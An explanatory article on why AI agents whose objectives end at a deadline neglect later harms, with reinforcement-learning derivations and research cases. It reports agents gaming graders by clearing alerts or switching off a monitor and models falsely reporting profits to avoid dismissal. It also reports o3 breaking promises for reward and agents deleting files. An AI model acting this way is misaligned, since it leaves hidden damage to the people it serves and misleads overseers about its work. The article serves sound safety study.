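# Neglect of consequences beyond the deadline by short-horizon agents

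## Deadlines, episodes and planning horizons

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. The agent has a short horizon if its objective covers only what happens up to a near deadline. Later consequences don't count toward the objective, so the agent may leave behind damage, irreversible changes, or hazards for other people to deal with. Some safety researchers nevertheless propose short horizons as a precaution, because an agent whose objective excludes the distant future has less reason to gather power.

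Suppose a company's web service has become slow, and at four o'clock an engineer tells an agent to have it responding by five. The service leaks memory, so a monitor alerts the engineer on duty and takes a server offline when its memory is nearly full. The agent switches the monitor off, all the servers come back, and at five every request gets an answer. At three in the morning the memory runs out and the service goes down, but the engineer on duty gets no alert because the monitor is still off.

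Tests of real agents have allowed much the same thing. ITBench is a set of simulated incidents for agents that do this kind of repair work, and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) notes that it counts an incident as mitigated once the alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a generic script that keeps restarting the software can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems in this way, clearing the alert without fixing the defect. This result concerns the scoring and does not show how often an agent would choose the trick.

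### Reward, return and the time limit

Designers often express an agent's objective through a reward, a number the agent receives after each action. In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the agent and environment take turns for a lifetime of *m* cycles, and the best agent is the one with the largest total reward over that lifetime. Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error, usually in episodes, which are limited periods after which the environment resets and the agent starts again.

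The quantity that the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of its future rewards. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set two versions side by side. Without a time limit, the return from step *t* onwards is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{\infty} \gamma^{i-t-1} R_i$$

Here *i* counts the steps, *R* is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more, so later rewards count for less and the endless sum stays finite. With a time limit *T*, the sum simply stops:

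$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{i-t-1} R_i$$

Because this sum has an end, γ can now be exactly 1, which means no discounting. Pardo and colleagues write that "the objective of the agent does not go beyond the time limit". If the limit is one step, the agent considers only immediate rewards. In an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, Dakara and abramdemski describe this as the most extreme form of myopia.

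A small example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much the two formulas differ. An agent chooses between a left branch that pays 10 at once and a right branch that pays 0, then 50, then −50. Without a time limit, the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A less patient agent will not wait for the 50, and a more patient one gives the later loss enough weight to prefer the left branch.

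With a deadline after the second step, the right branch is worth 50γ, and every agent with γ above 0.2 takes it, including one that does not discount at all. Raising the final loss from 50 to 5,000 does not change this choice, because the loss comes after the deadline and is left out of the sum. Without the deadline, a loss of 5,000 would make the right branch not worth taking at any discount factor.

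A horizon is a normal part of an agent's design, and designers should fit it to the task rather than remove it. Hutter describes an agent that can earn *l* days of rewarded holiday by first working √*l* days without reward. If it lives 110 days, it does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. If it lives forever, it always gains by working a little longer first, so it never stops and its total reward is zero. Discounting avoids this, and one can read the discount factor γ as the agent's chance of surviving each cycle. But Hutter points out that discounting introduces its own time scale, 1/(1 − γ), which is about 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

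Some tasks really do end at the time limit *T*, but many do not. In those, the limit serves only to give the agent more varied experience during training. Pardo and colleagues say developers commonly make the mistake of treating such a limit as a real ending, and so optimize the time-limited return for a task that has no time limit. Keeping a web service running is one such task. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *SRE-Marathon* that tests of agents for this work typically inject one fault, score the response and stop, whereas real operation continues. Their own test calls the agent every 120 seconds and gives it at most 110 seconds to act, and the service and its faults continue after the agent's turn ends. They add that tests made of separate episodes leave accumulated mistakes and collateral effects largely unmeasured, and these are the consequences at issue here.

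### Four meanings of "horizon"

Writers use "horizon" for at least four different things. The table separates them and gives each a value for one imaginary web-service agent.

| Term | What it fixes | The web-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | The stretch of interaction over which training rewards the agent | Simulated incidents of one hour |
| Planning horizon | How many steps ahead the agent looks when it chooses an action | Ten commands |
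| Horizon of concern | How far into the future outcomes matter to the agent, whatever it can foresee | The end of the week |
| Deadline | The moment after which nothing counts towards the objective or score; here, the moment of grading | Five o'clock |

This agent cares about the 3 a.m. crash even though nobody will penalize it for one. It may still switch the monitor off, because planning ten commands ahead might not reach 3 a.m. If its horizon of concern ended at 5 p.m. and nothing else changed, it would switch the monitor off even with perfect foresight.

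In ordinary research models, too, an agent's look-ahead can end before the deadline. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) models an investor and a trustee in a game that ends at step 10, with players who look 0, 2 or 7 steps ahead. At step 3, a player with a look-ahead of 2 ignores steps 6 to 10, although those steps count in full.

A short look-ahead can help an agent pursue a long-term objective. In *POMRL* (2022), the agent plans with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate its results. The best planning factor is low when the agent has little data and rises as it gets more. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the rewards of the next few steps to an estimate of the long-term value of the state the plan reaches, so it still gives weight to what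 comes later. In one control task, looking ahead 5 steps worked much better than looking ahead 1, and eventually as well as looking ahead 9.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines a short time horizon agent that learns a model of the real world and uses it to build a planning world, a projection that starts from the present state and stops after *N* steps. The agent finds the best plan in that projection, takes the corresponding action in the real world, and then builds a new projection, so it keeps acting indefinitely while planning only *N* steps ahead. It does not estimate the value of anything after step *N*, so its planning horizon and its horizon of concern are the same by design. Holtman presents the short horizon as a safety feature, partly because the agent never begins projects whose benefits come only after *N* steps.

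Holtman's agent also has a deadline that moves. The agent that must finish by five considers less and less of the future as five approaches, and it never considers the crash at three in the morning. Holtman's agent always looks *N* steps ahead, so a crash 30 steps away, beyond its window, has no weight now but counts once it is *N* steps away. This helps only if *N* steps are enough to prevent the crash.

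An agent may also be judged on what happens after it can no longer act. Fu and colleagues give an agent 60 minutes to repair a fault, then shut the agent down. They then grade the repair for 180 seconds under fresh traffic. The grading software also restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger, and checks that protected data and safeguards are intact. This catches repairs that worked when the agent declared itself finished but failed soon after. It could still miss a slow leak that takes ten hours to bring a service down.

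Developers can be wrong about where a training episode ends. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of a report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers have picked, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actually penalizes the model for failing to optimize. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because consequences after training ends could not have affected the model, but it may be much shorter.

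The episode a developer defines can differ from the incentivized episode, the period over which training pushes an agent to get reward. Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that each day can either take 1 reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, one might expect training to favour taking the 1. He reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple agents did learn this under policy gradients, a standard training method. Under Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, some agents learned to give almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm was supposed to ignore reward from later episodes. A developer who resets the environment every midnight therefore cannot assume that the agent's incentives stop at midnight. A model could also come to care about what happens after the incentivized episode. Training on ten-minute windows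 could in principle produce an agent that wants gold coins for all time.

### What counts as neglect

An agent neglects a loss if it gives that loss no weight because the loss falls after the deadline *T*. The time-limited return has no term for a loss after *T*, so the loss has no weight. The reason for the missing weight matters because other shortcomings can produce the same behaviour but call for different remedies.

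The agent may have failed to foresee the consequence. In tests by Clark and colleagues, agents that misdiagnosed a fault still repaired it 22 to 62% of the time, often by matching a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy. An agent that works this way can easily leave a defect behind without knowing it. It should act differently if told about the coming crash, while a neglectful agent would not.

The agent may instead discount the cost, giving it a small weight, so a large enough loss will still outweigh any given gain. If the agent neglects the cost, no loss is large enough to do so, as the example with the 5,000 shows.

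Alternatively, the agent may not regard the outcome as bad at all, perhaps because its objective puts no value on a service that few people use at night. Moving the crash to half past four would distinguish this from neglect. A neglectful agent would then prevent the crash, while an agent that sees no harm in it would still let it happen.

One can rarely tell from a single incident whether an agent neglects later consequences because its objective stops early or because it is unable to plan further, and the research literature sometimes doesn't separate the two. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), for example, considers a person who cares about a longer horizon than the agent is programmed, "or able", to optimize. More computing power may help an agent that is unable to plan further, but it only makes an agent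 whose objective stops early better at exploiting the period that counts. The paper's example of a trading agent is a clear case of an objective that stops early. If the company goes bankrupt, the agent's rewards and losses stop, but the people who deployed it may still have to pay the debts.

Neglect can do serious harm without power-seeking, which here means gaining or keeping resources, access or freedom from shutdown because they help with many different goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates the difference with a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. That may be very harmful, but the system would be power-seeking only if it also did something like hack into extra computers or resist being removed from the grid.

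By that standard, the agent that switched off the monitor did damage but did not seek power. The argument for short horizons is that some risk of such damage is acceptable if agents have less reason to hack into other computers or resist removal. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much power-seeking a short horizon prevents, and on whether preventing it outweighs the harm that the agent neglects.

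## Why an optimizer with a deadline gives no weight to what follows

An agent with no bad intentions and no errors in its reasoning can neglect the future simply because it is good at maximizing a sum of rewards that ends at the deadline. A two-state problem, which Pardo and colleagues call the Last Moment problem, is enough to show this.

### The Last Moment problem

The agent starts in state A. At each step it can stay there for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Once in B, the agent cannot leave, and it receives a reward of −1 at every further step. The episode ends after *T* steps, and for now the agent does not discount future rewards.

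We can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last step, jumping gives a reward of 1 and staying gives 0, so the agent should jump. With two steps left, jumping earns 1 and then loses 1, for a return of 0, while waiting to jump at the last step returns 1. With three steps left, jumping returns −1. The agent should therefore stay in A for *T* − 1 steps and then jump.

Now suppose that only the scoring ends at *T*, and the world continues for another *m* steps from wherever the agent is at that point.

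| When the agent jumps | Return by the deadline | True total after *m* more steps |
|---|---|---|
| At the last step | +1 | 1 − *m* |
| One step earlier | 0 | −*m* |
| Two steps earlier | −1 | −1 − *m* |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The agent picks the first row because it has the highest return. If *m* is greater than 1, never jumping would have been better overall. If the world continues for another 100 steps, the agent gains 1 point and someone else loses 100. The middle column does not contain *m*, so the size of that loss doesn't affect the choice.

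In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the weight of each reward stays fixed from start to finish, so the agent never changes its mind about how much a given step matters. In the Last Moment problem, it can plan the jump at step one and has no reason to revise that plan, unlike a dieter who gives in to temptation at the last moment.

### Why patience does not help

Without the deadline, a patient agent avoids the trap. If the agent discounts by a factor γ and the world never ends, jumping now is worth

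$$1 - \gamma - \gamma^2 - \gamma^3 - \cdots = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1-2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The jump has positive value only when γ is below one half. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, it is worth −98, so the agent stays in A forever.

The threshold is one half because γ works like the chance of surviving each step. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove that discounting by γ and surviving each step with probability γ give the same expected total. When γ is one half, there is an even chance of another step after each one. On average one step follows the jump, and the loss of 1 on that step cancels the gain of 1 from the jump. An agent that expects more than one further step should stay out of B.

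If the designer puts the deadline back and keeps the discounting, an agent with *k* steps left can jump at once or wait for the last step. The difference between the two is

$$\underbrace{\left(1 - \gamma - \cdots - \gamma^{k-1}\right)}_{\text{jump now}} - \underbrace{\gamma^{k-1}}_{\text{wait}} = \frac{(1-2\gamma)\left(1-\gamma^{k-1}\right)}{1-\gamma}$$

For any *k* above 1, this is positive when γ is below one half and negative when γ is above it. Impatient agents jump immediately with or without a deadline. Patient agents, which would never jump in an endless world, all jump at the last step when there is a deadline. So the deadline changes the behavior only of agents that would otherwise have behaved well. Raising γ from 0.6 to 0.99 to make the agent more far-sighted does not prevent the jump.

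### A diving robot and a queue of cars

Trained agents find such tricks by trial and error. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, which earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for every step it stays up. Falling ends the episode. In episodes of 300 steps, a version of the agent that also received the time remaining as an input learned to hop normally and then throw itself forward just before the end. They call this a "photo finish".

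If the simulation had continued, the robot would have fallen over. A dive at step 100 would have lost 200 steps of reward, but a dive at the very end gained some distance without losing any reward that counted toward the return. Nobody programmed the dive or penalized the robot for staying upright.

In a second task, Queue of Cars, the agent adjusts its risks to the time left. It drives a car stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit, and gets a reward of 1 only if it reaches the exit in time. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving forward one slot, or try to overtake. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but also a 10% chance of hitting oncoming traffic, which ends the episode.

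With unlimited time, the patient driver is certain to arrive, while a driver who always overtakes has about a 35% chance of arriving without a crash. With nine steps left to cover the nine slots, the patient driver's chance falls to 1 in 512, and the overtaker's is 13%. The agent given the time left learned to choose well between patience and overtaking at each position and moment. Agents without it could learn only a fixed habit for each position, and the habit varied from one training run to another.

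The agent's objective in this task doesn't count harm to the people in the oncoming car, so all the agent loses in a crash is its remaining chance of reaching the exit. That chance shrinks as the deadline approaches, so the agent has less to lose by crashing. If the car is two slots from the exit with one step left, it can't arrive in time whatever it does, so overtaking and waiting both have a value of zero.

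Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove a related result for agents that must stop when they run out of some resource. Such an agent becomes risk-seeking when it is close enough to the end and has little enough left to lose. In their example, an assistant has one answer left to give to a user whose remaining goodwill is worth 10 points. A very detailed answer earns 10 points with 95% probability and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. A moderate answer earns 10 with 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7.

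The moderate answer is better for the user. But the user leaves when the goodwill runs out, so the assistant can never lose more than 10 points. The assistant calculates that the detailed answer is worth 9 points and the moderate one 8, so it gives the detailed one. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would have no effect, because the assistant would still lose only 10.

### What an agent without a clock does

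To exploit a deadline, an agent has to be able to tell the last step from the others. State A looks the same at step 1 as at step *T*. An agent that sees only the state, with no clock and no memory, has to follow the same rule at both, and a rule of jumping from A would make it jump far too early. Pardo and colleagues conclude that its best policy is to stay put. (This is right for episodes of three steps or more. With exactly two, an agent that tosses a coin at each step averages a quarter of a point.)

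To an agent without a clock, the end of the episode seems to come at random. If it stays in A through episodes of 100 steps, one step in a hundred is the last. By the equivalence that Ribera Borrell and colleagues describe, this is roughly like acting in a task that never ends with γ = 0.99, where jumping is a bad choice. So in the Last Moment problem, the agent behaves much like a patient agent with no deadline.

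The Hopper agent without a clock did not learn to dive. When it also did not discount, its training became unstable, and it sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying up. Hiding the clock works less well as a safety measure in other tasks. Pardo and colleagues also built a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in another, where every move reduces the reward by 1 and the episode lasts three steps. The agent with a clock went for the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed where it was. The agent without a clock always set off for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time, because training had mixed up the values of early and late moments.

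Agents can also work out the time from other clues. In a running task, the distance covered so far roughly indicates how much time has passed. If every episode has the same length, an agent with a memory can count its steps. A designer who wants to conceal the deadline would therefore have to vary it and also remove anything that changes steadily during the episode. For tasks that continue after the time limit, Pardo and colleagues instead propose partial-episode bootstrapping, which adds an estimate of the later rewards at the cut-off.

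### Indifference and hostility

The agent in the Last Moment problem has no wish to cause the later losses. If state B gave a reward of +1 per step after the deadline instead of -1, the agent would still jump at the last step, because the jump itself would still earn +1. A hostile agent, which counted other people's later losses as its own gains, would stay in A to deny them the benefit. If B stayed a trap but the jump itself earned nothing, the hostile agent would still jump, while the indifferent agent would have no reason to prefer either action at the last step.

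*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the same indifference toward things that an objective leaves out for other reasons. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. Such an objective "may implicitly express indifference" to everything else in the room, and the robot may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. A loss after the deadline is harder to deal with, because the agent must receive the penalty before the deadline for it to count.

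Suppose preventing a later harm lowers an agent's score by *c* points before the deadline and saves other people *L* points afterwards. An agent that gives later losses a weight *w* will prevent the harm when *c* is less than *w* × *L*. For an agent that neglects later losses, *w* is zero, so it will prevent the harm only if doing so raises its score before the deadline.

The web-service agent from the earlier example has ten steps left and earns 1 point for each queued request it clears. If it doesn't switch the monitor back on, other people will lose 500 points when the service crashes overnight.

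In the first case, prevention takes no extra steps, because the command that clears the last request can also switch the monitor back on. The agent may well do this, but it earns 10 points either way, so its objective is no reason to choose one over the other.

In the second case, switching on the monitor takes one step, so the agent would clear nine requests instead of ten. It therefore leaves the monitor off. An agent with no deadline and a γ of 0.99 would give a crash 600 steps away a weight of about 0.0024. At that weight, avoiding a loss of more than about 416 points is worth giving up one step's reward, so this agent would switch the monitor on.

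An agent may cause harm after its deadline even when avoiding that harm would not lower its score. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) calls an objective strictly harmful if at least one of the policies that maximize it does strictly more harm "for no additional benefit". By analogy, a time-limited objective fails if any of the options tied for best is harmful. Whether the agent chooses a harmful option in practice depends on how training breaks ties.

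Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that, among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends toward the one closest to the model's original behaviour. They studied why models forget old skills and did not test for neglect of later consequences. If the same tendency holds here, a model that already had a habit of restoring monitors would keep it when it took no extra steps, but training would gradually remove the habit if it required one.

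Language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses the actions, may often be able to prevent later problems without losing any reward. *AdaStep* (2026), which proposes a training method for such agents, assumes a reward of zero at every step before the last and then 1 if the final state counts as a success. Under that reward, an agent that finishes early can use the spare steps to tidy up without losing anything. This no longer holds if rewards are discounted, because a later success is worth slightly less, or if tidying up might break the repair. If switching on the monitor has a one in a thousand chance of bringing back the fault, it lowers the expected reward by a thousandth of a point, and an agent indifferent to what happens after the deadline will leave the monitor off.

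### Where language-model agents may differ

The derivation assumes that the agent is a capable optimizer, knows when the deadline comes, and receives no reward after it. Language-model agents do not always meet these assumptions.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that a language model is not an optimizer until training makes it act as one. They ran models many times on the same tasks and measured how much of the error was consistent and how much was random. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share became. An agent like this might leave the monitor off in one run and restore it in the next for no reason connected with the deadline. But the models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are well behind current ones, and some kinds of training make errors less random.

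Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, so that one copy believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and the other believed it rewarded honesty. They then put both copies in a situation where finishing the task meant breaking a promise. With a version from early in the run, the copy that believed finishing the task was rewarded broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

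Reinforcement learning had made the model much more responsive to its predictions of what would score well, which brings it closer to the optimizer in the derivation. Højmark and colleagues caution that this tendency depends on context, so a model may pursue the score in a coding task but not in ordinary chat. An agent can also exploit a deadline without understanding it. The Hopper agent learned to dive over many attempts because diving raised its score.

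Knowledge of the deadline is less reliable, because a language model has no internal clock. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. When the agents knew only the total time, they reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. When every message also told them how many seconds were left, they reached one in 32%. When the limit was instead a number of turns, which they could count, they almost always reached a deal.

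Newer models vary widely in how closely they keep to a requested working time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on a task for a set period and let them look up the time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the instruction. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, Astra appeared to finish early and then slept until the period was over.

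Developers give some agents a countdown. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Task budgets* describes one that shows certain Claude models how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) they have left for a task. The budget is advisory, more a target than a hard deadline. Other agents may try to find out for themselves when a run ends. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation into agents that used an outside signal to do this. Those agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

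In many tasks the run ends when the agent declares itself finished, so the agent knows which step is its last. Assuming that an agent knows its deadline is therefore safer for ordinary assignments than the timing experiments suggest, although how language models behave in a last round is an empirical question.

The third assumption, that reward stops at the deadline, holds in much of current training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers typically run a program after each episode that returns 1 if the agent has solved the task and 0 if it has not. But a model may still give weight to what happens after the deadline, since it learned from human writing before anyone rewarded it for tasks.

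Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave small Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire about choosing between money now and money later. The models were several times more patient than people, though inconsistent from one context to another. In a second test, models were offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a stated deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive before the deadline, and the leading models chose it in 95 to 100% of cases. These models can evidently set aside what comes after a deadline when a question calls for it. Neither option harmed anyone, so the test doesn't show whether they would also set aside harm that came after the deadline.

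The grader can also consider what would happen after the deadline. Where no simple check exists, the *Guide* lists alternatives including a second language model that judges the final state, a list of separate criteria, or human raters. A human rater who notices at five o'clock that the monitor is off can lower the agent's score for a crash that would come at three in the morning, which gives the agent a reason to prevent it.

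## Damage, irreversible change, deferred risk and shifted cost

A rater who inspects the web service at five o'clock can see that the monitor is off, but some consequences are harder to notice or fix. By its deadline, an agent may have done damage, made an irreversible change, created a hazard that may do harm later, or left a burden for someone else to bear afterward.

The table gives a software example and a physical example of each. The web-service agent must get the service responding by five, and a repair robot must get a factory's cooling pump running before its shift ends at six.

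| Cost | How to recognize it | Web-service agent | Repair robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | An inspector could find it at the deadline | Deletes waiting customer orders to reduce the load | Floods the storeroom next door |
| Irreversible change | Nobody can restore the earlier state | Deletes the only copy of the error logs to free disk space | Drains the old coolant into a river |
| Deferred risk | Nothing has gone wrong yet, but something may | Leaves the monitor off | Blocks a safety valve that keeps opening |
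| Offloading | The cost would have come before the deadline if the agent had not moved it | Postpones a database clean-up from half past four to half past five | Skips a bearing change that is due that shift |

One action can belong in several rows. Deleting the orders causes damage, which is also irreversible unless the company has a copy to restore them from.

Damage happens before the deadline, so a designer can include it in the objective. Its consequences mostly come later, when customers complain about missing orders or the factory runs short of the stock that got wet. An agent whose score depends only on whether the pump is running at six o'clock gives these later consequences no weight.

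An agent can do serious damage even on a trivial task. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes the loss of "hundreds of days" of production work. These look like careless mistakes, and neither report suggests that a deadline influenced the agent.

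### Whether anyone can undo a change

Whether a change is reversible depends on who tries to reverse it and when. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of software agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. A compensable action cannot be exactly undone, but a further action can lead to an acceptable state at a known cost.

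An agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent has the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An agent often loses this authority at the deadline. The web-service agent can switch the monitor back on until 5:00, but after that someone else has to notice that it is off.

Undoing a change can also become more destructive with time, because other people build on the new state. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that someone else had edited after the agent did. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edits every time. A procedure that merged the versions kept those edits if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's. If they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

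*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) assigns costs to reversing an action. In its example, a shopping agent places an order and then tries to undo it, so that the item is back in its basket. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and adds it to the basket, at a cost of 1 per step. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, which costs 10 and raises the total from 3 to 12. The item may also sell out whenever the agent tries to add it, which means another search and another attempt, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit even though the order is reversible in principle.

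A reversible change that nobody notices in time can do as much harm as an irreversible one. If an agent switches off a service's monitor, a single command can switch it back on, but running that command after a crash does not recover the hours when the service was down. Likewise, unblocking a safety valve helps only if someone does it before the pipe bursts. In both cases, the chance that someone will notice in time matters more than whether the change can be undone.

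Resetting the agent does not solve this. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which often cannot be fully restored. Clearing the agent's memory to start a new episode may leave the valve blocked.

### Irreversible changes that the task required

Many ordinary tasks require an irreversible change. An agent that publishes a press release cannot make readers forget it, and a robot that demolishes a wall cannot put the same wall back. A side effect is a change that the task did not require, so these changes are not side effects. The robot would cause a side effect if it also cut a gas pipe that it could have avoided.

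In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an agent may take an irreversible action only if a person approves it. This seems sensible, because an irreversible action can be the right one, but mistakes do more harm when they can't be undone.

Deciding which actions need approval is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi give draft classifications for 536 software tools. Of the 203 that change something, they label 115 irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, the new rating matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and was more severe for 67. Many of these disagreements concern who might have seen a change or who has the authority to reverse it, so a tool's name is not enough to classify it.

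### Small hazards across many runs

Deferred risk is easy to dismiss in a single run. Suppose an agent saves a minute by leaving a temporary password in place, and this leads to a break-in once in 10,000 runs. Someone who checks one run will almost certainly find no harm. Across 10,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one break-in is about 63%.

Repetition alone does not make the shortcut wrong. If each run has a one-in-10,000 chance of a break-in that loses 5,000 minutes of work, the average loss is half a minute per run, which is less than the minute saved, however many runs there are. If a break-in loses 50,000 minutes, the average loss rises to five minutes per run, and the shortcut wastes more time than it saves. An agent that neglects what happens after its deadline takes the shortcut in both cases.

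Adding up the harm from each hazard separately can underestimate the total when one event can trigger many hazards at once. If the agent leaves the same password on 10,000 servers, an intruder who learns it can enter all of them in one night. The company cannot repair them all at once, so the total harm may be much greater than 10,000 times the harm of a single break-in. A robot that leaves a bolt slightly loose on thousands of pumps creates the same problem if all the pumps face the same heat wave. To find such risks, a designer has to examine the hazards left by all the runs together.

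### Offloading

Offloading means moving a burden from before the deadline to after it, where someone else bears it. The web-service agent does this when it postpones the database clean-up, which slows the service, from half past four to half past five. By then its score no longer depends on speed, so the slowdown affects the evening's users instead of the agent's score.

An offloading agent postpones the clean-up deliberately, in the sense that it does so because the effects will no longer count after the deadline. Changing the deadline can reveal this reason. If the deadline moved from five to six, the agent would postpone the clean-up until just after six, whereas an agent that had chosen half past five because the service was quiet then would keep that time.

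Work can also grow when an agent passes it on. The clean-up might take ten minutes in the afternoon but an hour in the evening, after more data has built up. The repair robot saves half an hour by skipping the bearing change, but the next crew may have to stop the pump for a day.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies groups of language-model agents that draw on a shared store of renewable energy. It measures how far and how long the store stays below the level at which it refills fastest. It also records later burdens, including fallback energy use, stress from deep discharge and lost capacity. Agents that drain the store get energy now, but later users may get worse service because the store holds less. The paper treats this as a failure of coordination. It would be offloading only if an agent drained the store because the later losses did not matter to it.

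### Limited liability

Shareholders of a limited company can lose their investment, but they don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that an agent that has to stop once a resource runs out can be in the same position. Their model builds on *The Survival Bandit Problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs and must stop when its budget reaches zero.

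Each reward raises or lowers the budget. If the agent has a budget *b* above zero and the outcome *Y* has a reward of *R*(*Y*), the reward that the agent counts is

$$\tilde{R}(Y,b) = \max\left(-b,\; R(Y)\right)$$

The agent counts gains in full, but it counts losses only until its budget reaches zero. The agent's principal, the person or organization it acts for, may still have to bear the rest of the loss.

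In the assistant example from the previous section, the budget is the user's goodwill, which is 10 points with one round left. Besides giving the moderate or the very detailed answer, the assistant can vaguely ask for more detail, which leaves the user neutral and earns 1 point.

| Reply | Possible outcomes | True average | Average the agent counts | Average loss left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
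| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Extreme, very detailed answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

With a budget of 10, the assistant counts both the 20 and the 100 as 10. This raises the moderate answer from 7 to 8 (9 − 1) and the extreme answer from 4.5 to 9 (9.5 − 0.5), so the assistant picks the extreme answer.

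The last column is the difference between what the assistant counts and the true average. The extreme answer looks better to the assistant because it leaves an average loss of 4.5 points to the user, compared with 1 point for the moderate answer. A larger budget makes the assistant bear more of the possible loss, so with one round left, it switches to the moderate answer once its budget is above 50.

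A fixed deadline leaves later losses out of an agent's objective. Limited liability also leaves out the part of a loss that exceeds the agent's liability, even if the loss comes long before the deadline. In *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), the agent plays until the planned last round or until its budget runs out, whichever comes first, so its choices can end play early.

An agent that can cause its own early end also has a reason not to, because it would lose the rewards of the remaining rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues split the value of an action into two parts. One is the reward the agent counts in the current round, with losses capped at the budget. The other is the value of the later rounds, which the agent receives only if it survives. The cap encourages risk and the value of the later rounds encourages caution, so the balance depends on how many rounds are left.

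A threat of dismissal can work like a budget that is about to run out. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had four models from 2025 report a company's yearly results. The models were told that repeated losses would lead to dismissal and that perhaps nobody would fully check their work. All four reported correctly in two profitable years. In the third loss-making year, each reported a false profit in two to four of its five runs. A false report may keep the agent in place for now, but the company's owners still have to deal with the loss.

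### When the principal looks further ahead

A gambling problem from Jarne Ornia and colleagues shows how the length of an agent's horizon changes its choice. The agent starts with $1. In each round it can take a sure $1 or toss a coin to win or lose $10. The toss is worth nothing on average, so an agent that had to pay all its debts would take the sure $1 every round.

The agent can lose only the $1 it has. With three rounds to play, its best plan begins with the toss and leaves it with about $6.88 on average, compared with $4 if it takes the sure dollar every time. But the agent's plan is worth only $1.25 on average to a principal who has to pay its unpaid debts.

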